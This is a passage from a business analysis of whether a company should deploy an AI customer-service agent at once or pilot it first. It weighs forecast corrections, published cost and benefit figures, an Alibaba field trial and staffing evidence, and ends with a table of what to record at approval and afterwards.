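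This company receives about 47,000 contacts in 17 days, enough for a pilot to measure the resolution rate to within a percentage point. The errors come from what a few weeks can't show, such as whether the staffing budget ever falls. Kahneman and Tversky's correction accounts for a pilot being only partly reliable. If results from such pilots have a correlation of 0.8 with final results, a pilot that shows a ratio of 1.0 implies a forecast of 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.925. This is barely above the threshold of 0.92, and the value of the pilot falls to $126,000, less than it costs. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the pilot is worth slightly less than it costs.

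CIO Dive reports that nearly three quarters of senior executives had successfully scaled fewer than a quarter of their AI pilots. Some of the unscaled pilots were probably bad ideas that testing correctly exposed, so the figure doesn't measure how often pilot results are misleading. If the company has earlier projects to compare with, the pooling formula gives a more careful estimate than the pilot alone.

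The forecast covers two years. A third year would add $1.5 million of planned benefit for $0.6 million of planned cost, raising the forecast return from 50% to 73%. The extra year helps a company much more after a pilot, when only agents that work reach the third year, than if it deploys at once and may have to pay for another year of a useless agent. A company should still be cautious about counting on a third year. Even among organisations with high AI maturity, only 45% keep their AI projects running for at least three years, according to Gartner (2025). Running costs may also change. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028 more than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending without an equivalent cut in staff. If the agent's own running cost doubled in the third year, that year would lose money on average even for an agent that met its forecast, because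 the expected cost would be $1.66 million against a benefit of $1.5 million.

The original model assumes that in the worst cases the company pays $8.0 million without reconsidering. If it instead stops when spending reaches twice the estimate, and gets no benefit from the unfinished project, the expected loss falls by about $0.2 million. The rule should allow exceptions. For example, if a pilot had shown a benefit ratio of 1.5 and finishing would cost another $4.0 million, the company should finish because it would get $4.5 million.

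Stopping a weak agent is worth more. If an agent has brought in half its forecast benefit or less after six months, the company should probably switch it off, since running it for another 18 months would save at most $1.125 million and cost $1.24 million with the average overrun. If running costs stayed at the planned $0.9 million, an agent that reaches half its forecast would still be worth keeping. Fin is easy to switch off because it has a pause setting and a hard limit on monthly use. But by then the company has already spent $0.8 million on building the agent, so the pilot is still the better way to find out whether it is weak.

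### Published figures in place of illustrative ones

The $5 figure is reasonable. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide*, which surveyed 207 American organisations, puts the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20, 23% more than a web chat and 47% more than an email. A chat therefore costs about $5.85 and an email about $4.90. These averages probably include managers, software and buildings that a company still pays for when it receives fewer contacts, so the saving per contact may be smaller.

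Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average cost ratio of 1.4 in the private sector and 1.8 across all 4,677 projects. The illustrative 1.38 is close to the private-sector average. Both averages cover only building costs, so applying them to the $1.2 million of running costs is a guess.

Two sources have enough detail to replace the benefit ratios. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations, who said 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return, while 20% failed outright. If the successes delivered their forecast benefits, the failures delivered nothing and the other 52% delivered half, the average ratio is 0.54. The size of the middle group and its ratio of 0.5 are guesses, and the survey isn't about customer service. The Oxford Global Projects data on 211 IT projects give an average ratio of about 0.83 if the projects without a severe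 shortfall met their forecasts on average.

| Input | Illustrative | Published | Deploy at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | $5 | $5.85 (web chat) | −0.57 | +0.28 |
| Average cost ratio | 1.38 | 1.4 (private IT projects) | −0.93 | +0.03 |
| Average cost ratio | 1.38 | 1.8 (all IT projects) | −1.73 | −0.11 |
| Average benefit ratio | 0.625 | 0.54 (Gartner) | −1.14 | −0.13 |
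| Average benefit ratio | 0.625 | 0.83 (211 IT projects) | −0.27 | −0.01 |

Replacing any one figure alone does not make immediate deployment profitable on average. The most favourable figures together ($5.85, 0.83 and 1.4) give an expected gain of $0.11 million, and the least favourable ($4.90, 0.54 and 1.8) give an expected loss of $2.0 million. The chance of a gain varies much less. With the illustrative benefit ratios and the published spread of IT costs, it is about 34%, even though the average loss has doubled.

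### Evidence from customer service

The published figures to compare with the plan's 30% resolution rate are too far apart to use. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* puts Fin's average at 51% across Intercom's customers, and Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that Fin resolves over 81% of Intercom's own support volume. Both figures come from sellers, since Anthropic supplies the model that Fin ran on. The 81% figure also comes from an unusually easy case, a software company answering questions about its own product.

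A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba is at the other extreme. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For 14 days nobody had the agent. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised it on standardised problems and handled all other chats themselves, while the remaining 345 worked as before. Only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the agent, and of those it took, it finished 35% without a person stepping in. The agent therefore finished 2% of all chats on its own, a benefit ratio of 0.07 against a plan of 30%.

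This is too pessimistic for a company deploying an agent now. The trial is more than two years old, and if evidence on task success has a half-life of six months, it would get about 4% of the weight of a current result. Alibaba also limited the agent to standard problems, and an older rule-based chatbot had already answered the easiest questions. Many companies already have a similar chatbot, and if it handles a fifth of contacts, the plan should count only the contacts that still reach a person.

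The trial's findings about the other links are more durable. Average chat duration fell by 3.2% across all chats, partly because workers had fewer distractions and gave more attention to the chats the agent never handled. Chats the agent handled alone took about half as long as a person's. When a problem was beyond the agent and a worker took over, the chat took about a fifth longer than if a person had handled it from the start, though customers were just as satisfied. When the worker took over only after the customer had become frustrated, ratings fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem. The $5 saving per resolved contact leaves out both effects.

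Alibaba's trial also shows that saving time does not always save money. Alibaba paid its workers per chat, including for chats suitable for the agent, whether the agent or the worker resolved them. Shorter chats therefore did not change what it paid workers for those chats during the trial.

Other companies seldom use the time saved to cut staff either. In *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, Gibson (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders. Only 21% had cut staff because of AI, by 16.7% on average over 18 months. The average cut across all the companies was therefore 3.5%, about an eighth of what a plan to resolve 30% of contacts would suggest. Another 7% had rehired people after earlier cuts. Companies can also save by not hiring. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and Gartner (2025) found a year earlier that 55% were handling more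 customers with a stable workforce. A growing company can therefore count the people it doesn't have to hire as savings, but one with a steady number of contacts has much less reason to count the $5.

### The decision

On these numbers, the company should not deploy the agent immediately. Whether to run the pilot depends mainly on its cost. At $0.2 million, the pilot roughly breaks even, and most unfavourable changes to the inputs turn it into a loss. At $50,000, it would pay for itself under any single change in the two tables. A cheap pilot is realistic for an agent sold per outcome, since 10,000 resolved contacts cost about $10,000 in fees and most of the remaining cost would be staff time.

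Before the pilot starts, the company should write down the rule for going ahead. Under the original model, the company needs a benefit ratio of 0.92, or about 276,000 contacts a year that the agent resolves and that reduce spending on staff or suppliers. The threshold should be higher if the company doesn't fully trust the pilot. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.99, or 298,000 contacts.

### What to record at approval and afterwards

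The project can join a future reference class only if someone records the forecast before the results come in. For their IT data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked for each project's name, type, scope, country, client, currency and price year, and added the industry themselves. They also asked for the cost, schedule, effort and benefits estimated at the final decision, and the actual figures for each. The record for an agent needs a few more entries.

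| At approval | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contacts per year that now reach a person, and which of them the agent may handle | The same counts each month |
| Share the agent will resolve, and the definition of "resolved" | Share with no further contact about the same problem within seven days, through any channel |
| Staff minutes per contact | Staff minutes per contact, including supervision and takeovers |
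| How the time will become money, and whose budget will fall | Change in that budget, allowing for the number of contacts |
| Cost of building and yearly cost of running, separately | Both actual costs, in the same prices |
| Low, middle and high estimates, and who made them | The original estimates, unrevised |
| Number of rival proposals the company rejected | Results of any that it later tried |
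| Model, contract and start date | Dates of any change of model or price |
| Spending limit and threshold for stopping | Date and reason if the company stopped, with costs and benefits until then |

The definition of "resolved" deserves the most care. At Alibaba, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, so a repeat rate is only informative when compared with the rate for contacts that people handled. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in their main analysis, but when they ran an hourly version, they found that repeat contacts had risen for the chats suited to the agent.

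Customers who deal only with the agent also need a way to report a failure. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) examined the American pensions agency's phone line, where automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month. On average, 87% of callers who answered a survey after their call said the agency had resolved their problem the first time, but callers who dealt only with the automated service never got that survey. Until April 2025 the agency also counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, so one caller could count several times.

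Costs are easier to record, but some companies lose track of them too. In a survey of 1,303 organisations, Gartner (2026) found that about 11% did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. An agent's cost records are most likely to omit the hours staff spend supervising it and the cost of abandoned pilots, just as the IT records omit terminated projects.

The comparison group is the hardest thing to keep. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left it with no comparison group. A company could avoid this by sending a random 5% of suitable contacts straight to people for the whole two years. If the plan is right, this costs about $75,000 a year in lost savings, but the company learns whether the agent still saves time after the first few weeks, which a pilot can't show.
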